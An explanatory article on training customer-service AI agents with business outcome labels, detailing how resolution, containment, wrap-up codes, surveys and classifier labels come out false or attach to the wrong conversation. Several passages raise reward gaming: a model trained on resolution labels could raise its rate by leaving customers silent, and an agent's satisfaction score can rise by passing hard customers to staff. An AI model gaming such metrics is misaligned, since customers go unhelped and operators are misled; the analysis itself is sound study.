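# Training customer-service AI agents on business outcomes when the outcome labels are wrong or belong to other conversations

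## Customer-service agents and the outcomes they are trained on

A customer-service AI agent is a program that talks with a company's customers by chat, email or telephone and tries to resolve their questions and problems. It uses a large language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Engineers give the model a knowledge base to search, tools to look up or change customer records, and written procedures for matters such as refunds. In a typical conversation, the agent works out what the customer wants and retrieves the relevant help article or account record. It then answers, asks a clarifying question, carries out an action or transfers the conversation to a human employee.

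Some agents are a single model working in a loop. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that handles questions about a referral programme, calling any of seven read-only tools until it has enough information to reply. Other agents divide the work among several models. Fin, sold by the software company Intercom, runs on nine models according to its product page, including separate ones to detect the language, retrieve help articles, write the answer and decide when to bring in a human.

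### What companies record

When a conversation ends, the company's software records how it went. The most important entry for training is *resolution*, which companies define differently. Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped (a confirmed resolution) or leaves after an answer without asking for more (an assumed resolution). *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, uses the share of sessions that users mark as resolved. Stoianov and colleagues count conversations that close without a human operator. They call this automation rather than resolution because a closed conversation may not have solved the customer's problem.

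Companies also record transfers to a human and whether the same customer comes back within a set period (repeat contact), which is 48 hours in the referral programme. Many send a short survey afterwards and keep the score. In call centres, the person or program that ends a contact usually picks a wrap-up code, such as "billing query, solved", from a list. This is also called a disposition code or resolution code.

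Each of these is an outcome label, the recorded result of a conversation, which can be used as the reward in training. The true outcome is what happened to the customer's problem, whether or not anyone recorded it. Companies have millions of labels, but they have to check each conversation separately to find out its true outcome.

Outcome labels are attractive partly because they are plentiful and partly because good grades from experts or another language model, the obvious alternative, do not guarantee good results with live customers. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent with an extra reward for matching templates drawn from human operators' answers. A language-model judge guided by those templates chose this version's replies over the final version's in 74.2% of the comparisons that did not tie. But in a nine-day randomized trial, the template-trained version closed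 78.6% of conversations without a human, while the final version closed 84.4%. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of the template-trained version's conversations and 0.9% of the final version's.

### From an outcome to a training signal

In training, a language model is a policy, which is a set of probabilities over what it may say or do next. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that the model gives response y when the conversation so far is x. Training changes these probabilities, and an outcome label r can guide the changes in several ways.

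The simplest method is imitation. Engineers keep the conversations labelled as successes, discard the rest, and adjust the model so that the kept responses become more probable. The general technique of training on examples of the desired output is called supervised fine-tuning. Fin announced a plan for the models that find and rank help articles to learn from successful conversations. Gao and colleagues apply the filter to people, extracting reasoning patterns from the dialogues of human experts with high resolution rates and five-star ratings. A model trained by imitation learns nothing from failures and copies everything in a successful conversation, including the parts that made no difference.

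Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps all the conversations and gives each a weight. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, recast reinforcement learning on logged data in this form. In its basic version the model maximizes

r₁ log π(y₁|x₁) + r₂ log π(y₂|x₂) + … + rₙ log π(yₙ|xₙ)

over n logged conversations. If r is 1 for "resolved" and 0 otherwise, the failures drop out of the sum and the method collapses into imitation of successes. It differs when the label has grades, as a survey score does, or when engineers standardize the rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. A conversation below the average then carries a negative weight, and training pushes the model away from what it did there. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the idea on simulated question-and-answer conversations. Mukherjee and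 colleagues also name the quality of the logged dataset as critical and leave that problem aside.

Engineers can also use outcome labels indirectly, by training a second model, called a reward model, to read a conversation and predict its label, for instance the probability that the system will record "resolved". The prediction then serves as the reward. A reward model can score an answer that no customer ever received, but because it learns to predict the label rather than the true outcome, it also learns any systematic mistakes in the labels.

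In policy-gradient reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses and learns from the reward each one earns. The update follows the average of

(r − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make response y more probable, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the reward one would expect in that situation anyway. The difference r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The baseline matters because conversations differ in difficulty. If nearly every password reset ends in a resolution, one more resolved reset says little about the reply, whereas a resolved dispute over a charge may say a good deal.

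Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, obtains the baseline by brute comparison. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, something scores each of them, and the advantage of answer k is

(rₖ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight answers to one customer's question, and six score 1 while two score 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each good answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each bad one about −1.73. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. Since all the answers face the same customer and the same question, difficulty cancels out, and the method needs no separate model to estimate it.

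### A conversation happens only once

A live service cannot supply that comparison. A customer who writes in about a missing parcel gets one reply and reacts to it, so the service cannot try eight replies on her and collect eight outcomes. An A/B test, which assigns customers at random to two versions of an agent, compares groups of customers and cannot show what a different reply would have done for this one.

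Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, study the same limit in office assistants that get one live attempt and one piece of feedback per task. One remedy is to train on the single attempt and take the baseline from the rewards of other tasks or from a learned model of the expected reward. Tan, Li and colleagues instead restore a saved copy of the workspace, rerun the task seven times offline, and have a frozen copy of the original model grade the reruns against a checklist built from the live feedback. GRPO then compares the seven grades. In their tests, a simulated user supplied the feedback. Training on the reruns raised a small open model's average score on research tasks by 10.66 points, compared with 5.63 for training on single attempts. On general office tasks, training on the reruns raised the score by 4.54 points, while training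 on single attempts lowered it by 0.44.

Customer service is a harder case because software can restore a folder of spreadsheets to its earlier state, but it can't do that to a customer. A company can easily rerun the agent's first reply offline, but anything after that depends on a guess about what the customer would have written back. A company that wants to train on live outcomes therefore needs a substitute for comparing different replies to the same customer. It can use a reward model that predicts the label for replies nobody received, or a baseline estimated from other customers' conversations, but both depend on recorded labels.

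### Fin Apex

The main deployed case is Fin Apex 1.0, the model that writes Fin's answers. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (26 March 2026) reports that nearly all of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations had moved to it the week before from models made by the large AI laboratories. Intercom started with an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download, and trained it further on its own customer-service data. VentureBeat reports that this training included reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes". Intercom's announcement does not mention reinforcement learning. Neither account gives the reward formula, so it is unclear whether the outcomes were used as rewards directly or through a reward model, and whether assumed resolutions counted as much as confirmed ones.

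Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolves 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading general-purpose models at the time. One large games company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when it switched to Apex 1.0. According to Fin, its successor, Apex 2.0, has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (statements the model made up). The 8.6% appears to be a relative increase, so it is not directly comparable with Apex 1.0's lead of two percentage points, which Fin gives as 2.8% in relative terms.

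Intercom also charges by the resolution, so the label that guides training is also used to measure performance and bill clients. Intercom's help page on billing, *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher), lists a price of $0.99 for each resolution, confirmed or assumed. (*Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by the payments company Stripe, contradicts the help page by describing a charge only when the customer confirms.) A transfer to a human also costs $0.99 if the client has written it into a procedure for Fin to follow, but it is free if the customer asked for a person. Intercom reported that Fin was resolving almost two million issues a week, which at this price comes to roughly $100 million a year, about the recurring revenue it reported.

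This limits what the published gains can show. Resolution rate counts the same kind of label that supplied the reward. The rate rises if a new model solves no more problems than the old one but more customers leave without asking another question, and it would not take many such customers to produce a two-point lead. Nothing published suggests this happened. The drop in hallucinations is some evidence against it, and a confirmed resolution at least requires the customer to write something. Settling the question would still require evidence from outside the label. Stoianov and colleagues report an example from an eight-day A/B test of their final agent against an older scripted bot. The share of conversations closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. If the agent had only been turning customers away, repeat contact would probably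 have risen.

### Other vendors and other rewards

Intercom's competitors are vaguer about how they use live outcomes. Lu (2025) explains in *Engineering fast, performant AI agents through fine-tuning* that Decagon, another seller of customer-service agents, begins with supervised fine-tuning and then adds reinforcement learning. The rewards may come from automated metrics, human preferences or a learned reward model, but Lu does not list live resolutions among them. Microsoft reports that Decagon monitors resolution rate and customer satisfaction in live use and feeds signals from customer interactions back into the system. This is compatible with training on outcomes, but Microsoft does not say that Decagon does so. Decagon's training methods matter somewhat because models it trained itself carried over 80% of its model traffic by March 2026, according to Lu (2026) in *Introducing Decagon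 Labs*.

Other companies have people or models review the agent's work and train on the findings. At Airbnb, human support staff annotate the system's suggestions while they serve customers, noting which of two replies is better, whether they used the suggestion and why, and what knowledge was irrelevant or missing. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks. Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, trains its agent on reviewed failures because, according to *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), no verifier can certify a whole conversation as correct. An outside model inspects conversations continuously, further checks confirm each failure, and the agent learns from a corrected version of its first wrong decision. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell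 from 6.42% to 1.97%.

ByteDance's OlaMind gets its reinforcement-learning rewards from rubrics. A language-model judge scores each answer for dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use, and checks it against weighted criteria written for that conversation. A second training stage adds penalties for risky promises, hallucinations and excessive length. The training algorithm is GRPO, which fits because the judge can score any number of answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues then randomly assigned live users to OlaMind or the existing system. In community support, over 14,100 sessions, the rate of sessions marked resolved rose by 28.92% and the rate of transfers to a human fell by 6.08%. In livestream support, over 8,800 sessions, the resolution rate rose by 18.42% and the transfer rate fell by 7.12%.

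These figures are in one respect stronger evidence than Apex's, because reinforcement learning did not use the users' marks as its reward. They are still not fully independent of training, because OlaMind learned from human experts selected by their resolution rates and star ratings.

Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026), in *RL-ADA*, train a small banking agent without real customers. A second model plays the customer and is rewarded for luring the agent into choosing the wrong tool, while a third, fixed model judges how each conversation went. On only twelve test scenarios, the share in which the agent chose the right tool rose from 75% to 100%, and the share it passed under strict criteria rose from 25% to 50%, but the share of outright failures stayed at 33%. The strict criteria include a minimum score on the training reward itself, so the strict pass rate has the same circularity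 as Apex's figures, on a smaller scale. For live use, *RL-ADA* proposes replacing the judge's score with outcome labels from records that companies already keep, namely resolution markers, callback rates and escalations.

### False labels and misplaced labels

Outcome records can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. For example, a customer's internet connection keeps dropping, and on Monday the agent tells her by chat to restart her router. This doesn't help, so she gives up and closes the window, and the system records a resolution. That label is attached to the right conversation, but it is false because her problem wasn't resolved.

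On Tuesday she phones, a technician replaces the router, and she gives five stars in the survey that follows. If the software files her survey under Monday's chat, the rating is accurate but attached to the wrong conversation. Monday's chat then has a false link, and Tuesday's call, which earned the stars, has a missed link. Training would now reward the advice to restart the router for two unrelated reasons. Asking the customer whether Monday's chat solved her problem would correct the first error. To find the second, the misfiled survey, someone has to check which contact the survey was about, because the customer would correctly confirm that she gave five stars.

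## How outcome labels come to say the wrong thing

The software wrongly labelled Monday's chat about the failing internet connection as resolved because the customer went silent. Labelling an unresolved conversation as resolved is called a false success. The opposite mistake, a false failure, is a resolved conversation labelled as unresolved. How often each occurs depends largely on whether the label comes from a timer, an employee, the customer or a program that reads the customer's messages.

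### Silence counted as success

Intercom decides whether Fin resolved a conversation by what the customer does after Fin's last answer. An affirmative reply such as "Ok thanks" or "That helped" counts as a confirmed resolution, and silence counts as an assumed one. A follow-up question or a request for a person normally prevents both. Intercom also excludes conversations in which Fin only returned a greeting, or asked a clarifying question that the customer never answered. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom removes the resolution.

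These exclusions remove some false successes but not all of them. According to Intercom's help page, a customer who is frustrated with an answer and leaves counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and transfers her. Intercom also records a resolution when a customer asks for a person but stops replying at the point where the client has set Fin to collect information before the transfer. The rule can also produce false failures. It has no stated exception for a customer who returns to the same conversation with a different question, so her return may erase a real success.

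Intercom's clients have argued with the company about how it credits resolutions to Fin, its AI agent, since at least January 2025. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on Intercom's user forum, describes a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums. Its staff stepped in when they saw Fin give a wrong answer, because a broken camera meant a queue of waiting visitors. If the customer had not yet asked for a person, the system still credited Fin with a resolution. By bosbeest's account, Intercom designed it this way so that clients could not avoid the fee by interrupting correct answers. A support engineer said that a resolution is assumed 24 hours after Fin's last answer, and a later participant in the thread pointed out that only messages from the customer interrupt this waiting period. When an employee solves the problem, the label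 "resolved" is true of the customer's problem but misattributes the solution to Fin, so training on it would reward Fin's wrong answer.

On 21 May 2025 Intercom announced that it would stop counting conversations in which an employee replied after Fin. Within two weeks it withdrew the announcement, explaining that it had described its billing incorrectly. In the meantime bosbeest had posted a count in a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025). Over four weeks Fin took part in 40 tickets and the system marked 16 of them resolved, but on bosbeest's reading Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. Fin's resolution rate would then be 17.5% instead of 40%. (bosbeest's own figure of 12.5% is an arithmetic slip.)

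Other clients disagree about how common the problem is. Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, reports that many of the conversations one company assumed were resolved were not, mostly where the query was complex or personal. But a participant in a thread started by evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, has audited Fin's resolutions at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically finds only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. This participant mostly blames customers who ignored Fin's instructions or disliked a correct answer. But a customer who couldn't follow the instructions still has her problem, so the label is false for training purposes. The businesses also differ, and a help article is more likely to settle a question about software than a fault in a theme-park camera.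 All of these are clients' own accounts, and none comes from a random sample checked against a published standard.

Researchers have better data on silence in chats with human staff. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied 332,978 contacts at an American telecommunications company. In 24.4% of them, the customer wrote a question while waiting in the queue and nothing after an employee joined. The researchers read 650 of these conversations, trained a classifier on them, and estimated that 51.8% of the silent customers had already left, while the rest had been served and had not replied. Silence was therefore weak evidence of service. By this estimate, 17.7% of all customers gave up waiting, but the company recorded only 5.1%. As far as the researchers know, every company assumes that its silent customers were served. These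 rates do not carry over to AI agents, which answer at once and so have few customers who leave a queue.

A timer can also end a conversation too early. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, examined 70,662 chats at an American food-delivery company. Only 5,145, about 7%, ended with an explicit sign of success, such as thanks. The researchers matched another 96 to customers who came back within an hour because the system had cut them off, and could not classify the remaining 93%. From the 96 known cases they estimated that 19% of all the chats had closed prematurely, with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, giving a plausible range of roughly 8% to 30%. The estimate depends on those 96 being typical of all premature closures, which is doubtful because the researchers could verify only customers who complained about the cut-off and mentioned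 an identifiable order or place. Counting all 436 returning customers who complained gives a firm lower bound of 0.6%.

Some companies require more than a customer's silence before they count a conversation as resolved. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets a wait of 72 hours and requires an AI evaluation to confirm that the agent's response was relevant. The longer wait gives a dissatisfied customer more time to return, and the evaluation should catch answers to the wrong question. It would not catch the advice to restart the router, which was relevant but didn't work. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* treats silence more cautiously. This 2026 study covers 67 episodes in which people asked an AI system for buying advice. In 49 of them the user sent no relevant later message, and in the other 18 nobody reported a purchase or a decision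 against one. The study classes all 67 outcomes as unobserved rather than as failed sales.

Confirmed resolutions are more reliable than assumed ones, but customers can only confirm what they know at the time. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, notes that a customer may approve an answer and later find out it was wrong. The problem grows when the agent can also take actions. Another participant in evidueMaker's thread describes a customer who leaves happy because Fin told her a refund was on its way, when the billing system never issued one. Osmundsen asked Intercom to report how many customers open a new conversation within a chosen period after an AI resolution, and Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. This metric helps identify customers who return by chat, but not those who turn to another channel.

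### Containment

Many companies use a still looser measure, usually called containment, which counts every conversation in which no human agent took part. Stoianov and colleagues call this automation. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved only if Fin gave an answer and the customer did not then ask for more. Containment requires neither. If a customer ignores a clarifying question and gives up, the conversation is not resolved under Intercom's rule, but it is still contained.

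OpenAI's *Ada uses GPT‑4 to deliver a new customer service standard* reports that Ada, which sells customer-service agents, found that an earlier version of its product contained 70% of conversations but resolved 30%. If Ada had trained on containment as its outcome label, at least four in every seven recorded successes would have been false. Ada was promoting the replacement product, and its own language-model judge decided which conversations counted as resolved. The judge agreed with human readers 80–90% of the time, so disagreements could explain at most half of the 40-point gap, even if they all went in the same direction.

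Automated telephone menus have long had the same problem, because a caller who got what she needed and a caller who gave up both hang up. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of callers to one such system had abandoned it. The ambiguity remains in newer systems. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that operates a company's support software. They count a session as automated if the customer does not reply before a timeout, and treat anything she writes later as a new session. They judge quality separately, using grades from employees who did not know which system had handled each session.

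Containment also produces false failures. Some problems need a person, and an agent that promptly hands such a problem to an employee may have done the best thing available. Even if the employee then solves it, the conversation is recorded as one the agent failed to contain.

### Codes chosen by employees

Call-centre employees choose wrap-up codes between calls. According to Call Centre Helper's *What is a Wrap-Up Code?*, the telephone system holds back the next call while they enter the type of call, its outcome and any next step. This delay gives centres a reason to keep the time short. The examples in Google Cloud's *Disposition codes and lists* include "Issue Resolved", "Escalated", "Satisfied" and "Unsatisfied". An employee who chooses one of the last two is recording how the customer felt about the employee's own service.

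A list of codes causes errors if it is too long or too short. Call Centre Helper warns that too many codes discourage staff from looking for the most accurate one, and that some calls fit no code at all. Most advisers can memorize around 20 codes. The computing help desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave its staff 93 categories, but *Analyzing HPC Support Tickets* (2020) found that they often used only a handful.

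No published audit appears to measure how often customer-service staff choose the wrong outcome code, and most companies may not know their own rate. Rains, an analyst at the support-industry association HDI, reported in 2012 that 57% of support organizations did not measure how accurately they categorized tickets.

The closest measurement comes from Belgium's out-of-hours medical phone line, where operators assign each call to a protocol. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* reports an audit of 164 calls that operators had filed under "unwell for no clear reason". The category was right for 27% of them. In 31%, the operator had missed a keyword that pointed to another protocol, and in 14% the operator had made some other mistake. Another 23% had no suitable protocol on the list, and the remaining 5% involved communication problems. The audit covered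 only a catch-all category, where errors collect, and the codes described symptoms rather than outcomes, so the error rate for ordinary wrap-up codes could be far lower.

Catch-all codes do a different kind of damage because they are uninformative rather than wrong. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2025), which oversees the IRS, reviewed about 96,000 tickets for faults in the agency's computer systems. In 79,644 of them, or 83%, staff had chosen a cause such as "Other" or "General Failure", or no cause at all. In a later audit, *Incident and Service Ticket Management Needs Improvement* (2026), TIGTA was still recommending that the IRS follow its own procedures for data-quality reviews.

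None of this shows whether false successes or false failures are more common in outcome codes. False successes seem more likely, because an employee who chooses "follow-up required" over "resolved" may create another task and admit that the call didn't work. But some centres score staff on the accuracy of their codes, which gives them a reason to avoid false successes.

Borovkov and colleagues measured false failures in a related kind of label. In the system they describe, employees first accept or reject the actions that the AI proposes, and their decisions train a second model that judges which actions the AI may carry out alone. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejections from four days of use and attributed 37.2% to the employee's personal preferences or to optional steps, not to errors by the AI. These labels concern single steps rather than whole conversations, but a model trained directly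 on them would treat a good deal of acceptable work as failure.

Companies can have a model choose the outcome label. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) tests models on real calls from Dialpad, a business-telephone company. The models must pick each call's outcome from 30 fixed labels. Pressure to take the next call does not affect a model's choice as it can a human agent's, but the model still cannot choose a label that is missing from the list.

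### Surveys

In a survey, the customer provides the label, usually soon after the conversation. Most customers don't reply, and those who are pleased or angry may be more likely to reply than the rest. The company's settings can also limit who gets a survey. According to one participant in bosbeest's first thread, Intercom sends satisfaction surveys only after 250 characters, which would leave out the shortest exchanges. A missing reply doesn't create a false label unless the company fills the gap with a guess.

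Customers who do reply may be rating something other than how the agent handled the conversation, which is what training needs to measure. A customer who asks for a refund after the deadline and receives a polite, correct refusal may give one star because she dislikes the policy, the price, the product or the time she spent waiting. TIGTA (2012) reports that American taxpayers audited by post, when surveyed, pointed to the difficulty of getting through by telephone. Voicemail had picked up 70% of calls to the examiners, and the examiners had not promptly returned 39% of those. A low score from one of these taxpayers might be a poor measure of how the examiner eventually handled the call.

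Scores can also depend on the work an employee is given. *Data Mining Approach for Analyzing Call Center Performance* modelled quality scores at a call centre and found that the product, the employee and the date affected them more than how employees managed their time. Staff who served certain products had more opportunity to exceed expectations. Gao and colleagues chose human experts by their five-star ratings when they built OlaMind. If customers' ratings also depend on the product, this method partly selects people with easier products.

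Surveys therefore produce false failures when customers give low scores to an agent that correctly delivered bad news, and false successes when they rate a friendly, confident answer before trying it. The customer in Monday's chat might well have given five stars if the survey had reached her while the router was still restarting.

### Classifiers that read the customer's reply

When a customer replies to Fin's answer, Intercom's system classifies the reply as positive feedback, negative feedback or no feedback. Positive feedback counts as a confirmed resolution, no feedback can lead to an assumed resolution, and negative feedback leaves the issue unresolved. For years a large language model did this classification. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (September 2025) tests whether a much smaller and cheaper model could replace it.

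The small model, a version of ModernBERT with 395 million parameters, reads only Fin's last turn and the customer's last turn. It predicts the type of feedback, whether the customer asked a follow-up question, and whether the customer ended the conversation. Intercom trained it on 900,000 interactions in English and tested it on another 99,000. It scored 96.5% on the type of feedback.

The 96.5% is the rate at which the small model agreed with the large language model, which had written the labels for both the training and the test data. It is not a measure of accuracy. If the large model took every "ok" for praise, a small model that copied the mistake would score higher on this test than one that read "ok" correctly.

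Intercom therefore had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning, label 5,000 of the test examples independently. Precision is the share of the messages placed in a category that belong there, here by Sonnet's judgement. The large model's precision was 0.86 for positive feedback and 0.77 for negative feedback, and the small model's was 0.85 and 0.76. By Sonnet's judgement, the large model was wrong about roughly one in seven of the messages it labelled positive and almost one in four of those it labelled negative. Wrongly labelling a message as negative can make a conversation with a satisfied or neutral customer count as a failure.

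Both models also missed about 23% of the messages that Sonnet labeled negative. If the system records a complaint as no feedback and the customer leaves, it can then count the conversation as an assumed resolution, although the separate check for follow-up questions may catch some of these cases. Sonnet is also a model and can mislabel messages, so the true error rates could be higher or lower.

Intercom publishes two of the large model's mistakes. In one, Fin asked a customer to say if she still needed help checking a deposit, and asked whether she would like to give more details. She replied "Ok". The large model labelled this positive feedback. Under Intercom's rule, that label would count the conversation as a confirmed resolution, even though the customer had just agreed to explain her problem.

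In the other, Fin told a customer that only the human support team could unlock her card and asked her to say if she wanted to speak to someone. It then asked in a second message whether that was what she was looking for. She wrote that she needed to unlock the card and added "Yes please". Her "yes" fitted either question, but the large model treated it as an answer to the second and recorded praise. She was accepting the offer to speak to a person, which counts under Intercom's own rule as a sign that the issue is not resolved.

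The small model correctly classified both replies as no feedback, even though it had been trained on the large model's labels. This can happen when the large model's mistakes are inconsistent, because the small model learns the more common, correct pattern. Over the 5,000 messages, however, the large model was slightly more accurate.

Even if a labeler interpreted every message correctly, it would still mark a case resolved when a customer thanks the agent for a refund that never arrives. Judging the customer's mood from the transcript is even harder. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. In that study, automated ratings matched human ones 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

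Engineers can also write the assumption about silence into a classifier's instructions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) prints the criteria that a language model follows when it scores calls. On customer experience, the model must answer yes if the experience was positive or neutral and the customer showed no dissatisfaction at the end of the call, so a call passes even if the customer quietly gave up.

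## How an outcome reaches the wrong conversation

Companies keep the parts of a customer's history in separate systems and match them afterwards, so they could attach the customer's five-star rating for Tuesday's phone call to Monday's chat.

### Joining the records

The chat platform stores each transcript under a conversation number, and the telephone system stores the caller's number and the time of the call. A ticketing system holds the case and the name of the employee responsible for it, and a survey tool holds the scores. A survey that appears inside the chat window carries the chat's conversation number, so it is easy to match to the transcript. A survey sent by text message the next day may carry only a phone number. The company then has to match it to a conversation by customer and time, or by employee and time, and several conversations may fit.

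A participant in evidueMaker's thread explains how to find customers who contacted a company again after Fin had resolved their conversation. The company exports the resolved conversations, with each customer's email address and the time of the resolution, and the contacts from its email, telephone and other chat systems. It puts the email addresses in lower case and the phone numbers in one format so that records for the same person match. Then it matches the lists by customer and flags every contact on another channel within 72 hours of the resolution. Repeating this with a seven-day window shows how much the count depends on the length of the window. Finally, someone reads a sample of the flagged contacts, because some will be about a new problem.

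This procedure can still miss real returns or count unrelated contacts as returns. If a customer chats under her work email and phones from her own mobile, the two records share no details, so the company misses the link. If another customer asks about a delivery on Monday and a password on Wednesday, the procedure wrongly counts Wednesday's question as a sign that Monday's answer failed. Lengthening the window finds more real returns but also more unrelated contacts.

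Matching by customer also requires knowing who the customer was. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) used old bank call records to estimate how often callers ring back within 24 hours. The records identified the caller in only half of the calls, so the estimate uses only those calls. It would be wrong for callers as a whole if unidentified callers ring back more or less often than identified ones.

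### Codes entered late

Employees sometimes delay choosing a wrap-up code after a contact ends. In Google's contact-centre platform, they can switch to wrap-up status and enter the code then. By default, the platform attaches this code to the employee's most recent call or chat, according to Google Cloud's *Configure disposition timing*. If an employee solves a refund problem by chat, takes a quick call about opening hours, and only then enters "refund issued, resolved", the code goes to the call. The call now has a false link and the refund chat has a missed link, although the employee chose the right code.

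Companies can change this default so that the platform shows a list of recent sessions, limited by number or by hours, and the employee picks one. This works as long as the employee remembers which session was which.

Correcting a code can cause a further mismatch. If a company lets employees change a session's code afterward, they have 15 to 30 minutes after the session ends to do so. The platform saves the change as a new entry in the customer database and keeps the original, but it overwrites the separate file that describes the session. Training data drawn from the original database entry would therefore contain the old code, while data drawn from the file would contain the new one. Google Cloud advises treating the latest code as the final outcome. A company that does this can still miss a correction if it collects the data too early, because codes become available to other software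 15 minutes after a session ends, when employees may still change them.

Late codes reach an AI agent's training data if the agent had passed the contact to an employee, or if engineers train the agent on employees' own conversations. A late code usually attaches to the next contact in the queue, so the error is close to random with respect to how the first contact was handled, although employees are more likely to fall behind after long and difficult contacts.

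### Transfers

When one party transfers a conversation to another, the company has to decide whose outcome it was. Genesys' *Specify wrap-up codes* explains that in its contact-centre software, an employee can give an interaction only one wrap-up code, and choosing a second replaces the first. After a transfer, the receiving employee can add another code, so the interaction can carry two, and Genesys' client has to choose which to count.

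That choice is harder if the order of the codes is unreliable. In *Order of wrap up codes when call is transferred* (2020), a client compares two transferred calls that followed essentially the same path. In both, the first employee chose a code before the second did, but the system displayed the codes in a different order on each call. A training pipeline that took the last code shown would have used the first department's code for one call and the second department's for the other. In *Wrap-Up Code Mismatch After Interdepartmental Transfer* (2025), another client reports that the receiving employee saw only the first department's list of codes, so the right one may not have been available. Neither report shows how common the problem is.

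The same question arises with survey ratings, and software companies assign them to employees differently. Suppose Ana works on a problem for a month, Ben sends the final reply, and Carla is the assigned employee when the customer's rating arrives. Zendesk gives the rating to Carla because she is the last assignee. Gladly gives it to Ben because he sent the last response (*How are CSAT ratings attributed?*, 2025). HappyFox assigns it based on whether a reply or a change in the ticket's status triggered the survey (*Which agent gets the survey credits?*). A rule based only on the end of a case would not give Ana the rating, despite her month of work.

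Intercom's rule also assigns ratings to people ahead of its AI agent, Fin. In *Conversatio Rating Agent Attribution API*, agusvqz (2025) asked why the employee credited with a rating was sometimes not the author of the last message. An Intercom employee replied that the rating goes to the last human who wrote to the customer, and to Fin only if no human did. If an employee replies once and Fin then solves the problem, the employee gets the rating. If a customer gives one star because Fin wasted half an hour before an employee stepped in, the employee gets that rating too.

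In all of these cases the rating belongs to the right conversation, but the wrong party receives the credit. A rating can also arrive before a case is solved and stay attached to it. In *CSAT Being Given to Incorrect Agent* (2021), a client describes a customer who gave a bad rating while the first employee's ticket was still open. When she called back, a second employee solved the problem, closed the duplicate tickets, and received the bad rating. A Zendesk product manager recommended sending the survey some time after the ticket is solved. The customer would then have a result to judge, but her one score would cover both employees.

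Sometimes the party that handled a conversation first gets no label. Meesschaert, another Zendesk client, found that one team got no survey results for the contacts it escalated, so its response rate was much lower than other teams'. Its ratings came only from the cases it kept.

An AI agent that transfers its hard cases has the same gap in its record. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe how the digital bank Nubank surveys customers separately about its AI agents and its human experts. They point out that an AI agent's satisfaction score can rise if it sends difficult or frustrated customers straight to a person. Nubank's AI agent for card deliveries scored within 10 percentage points of the experts, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the experts were presumably dealing with the customers that the AI agent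 had passed on.

Separate surveys at least keep one score from covering both Fin and an employee. Sher explains in *Analyze and report on Fin AI Agent CSAT* that an Intercom client can place one survey before an employee joins the conversation and another at the end. If the client instead places a single survey after the transfer point, customers receive it whether they dealt with Fin, an employee or both.

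Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) describes a new category, "assisted escalation", for conversations in which the AI agent contributed before an employee completed the resolution. This avoids crediting the AI agent with the whole success. But the category includes both agents that found the cause of the problem and agents whose wrong answers the employee had to undo, and training would need to treat the two very differently.

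Errors in crediting outcomes after a transfer are far from random, because the agent helps decide whether a transfer happens. Its choice affects both which conversations it is rated on and how well it does in them.

### Customers who come back elsewhere, or too late

A customer's return is often the best evidence that an earlier answer failed, but it can correct the label only if it is linked to the earlier conversation. Under the rule Sher describes, when a customer emails or phones instead of returning to the same conversation, the record misses that link and the first conversation stays marked as resolved.

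It is hard to say how often this happens. evidueMaker asked other clients whether the share was nearer 2% or 20%, and nobody gave a figure within three months. The client who had audited a few sets of Fin's resolutions found customers who abandoned the chat, came back on another channel and immediately asked for a person. Each case appears in the data as a success for Fin followed by an unrelated contact that needed an employee.

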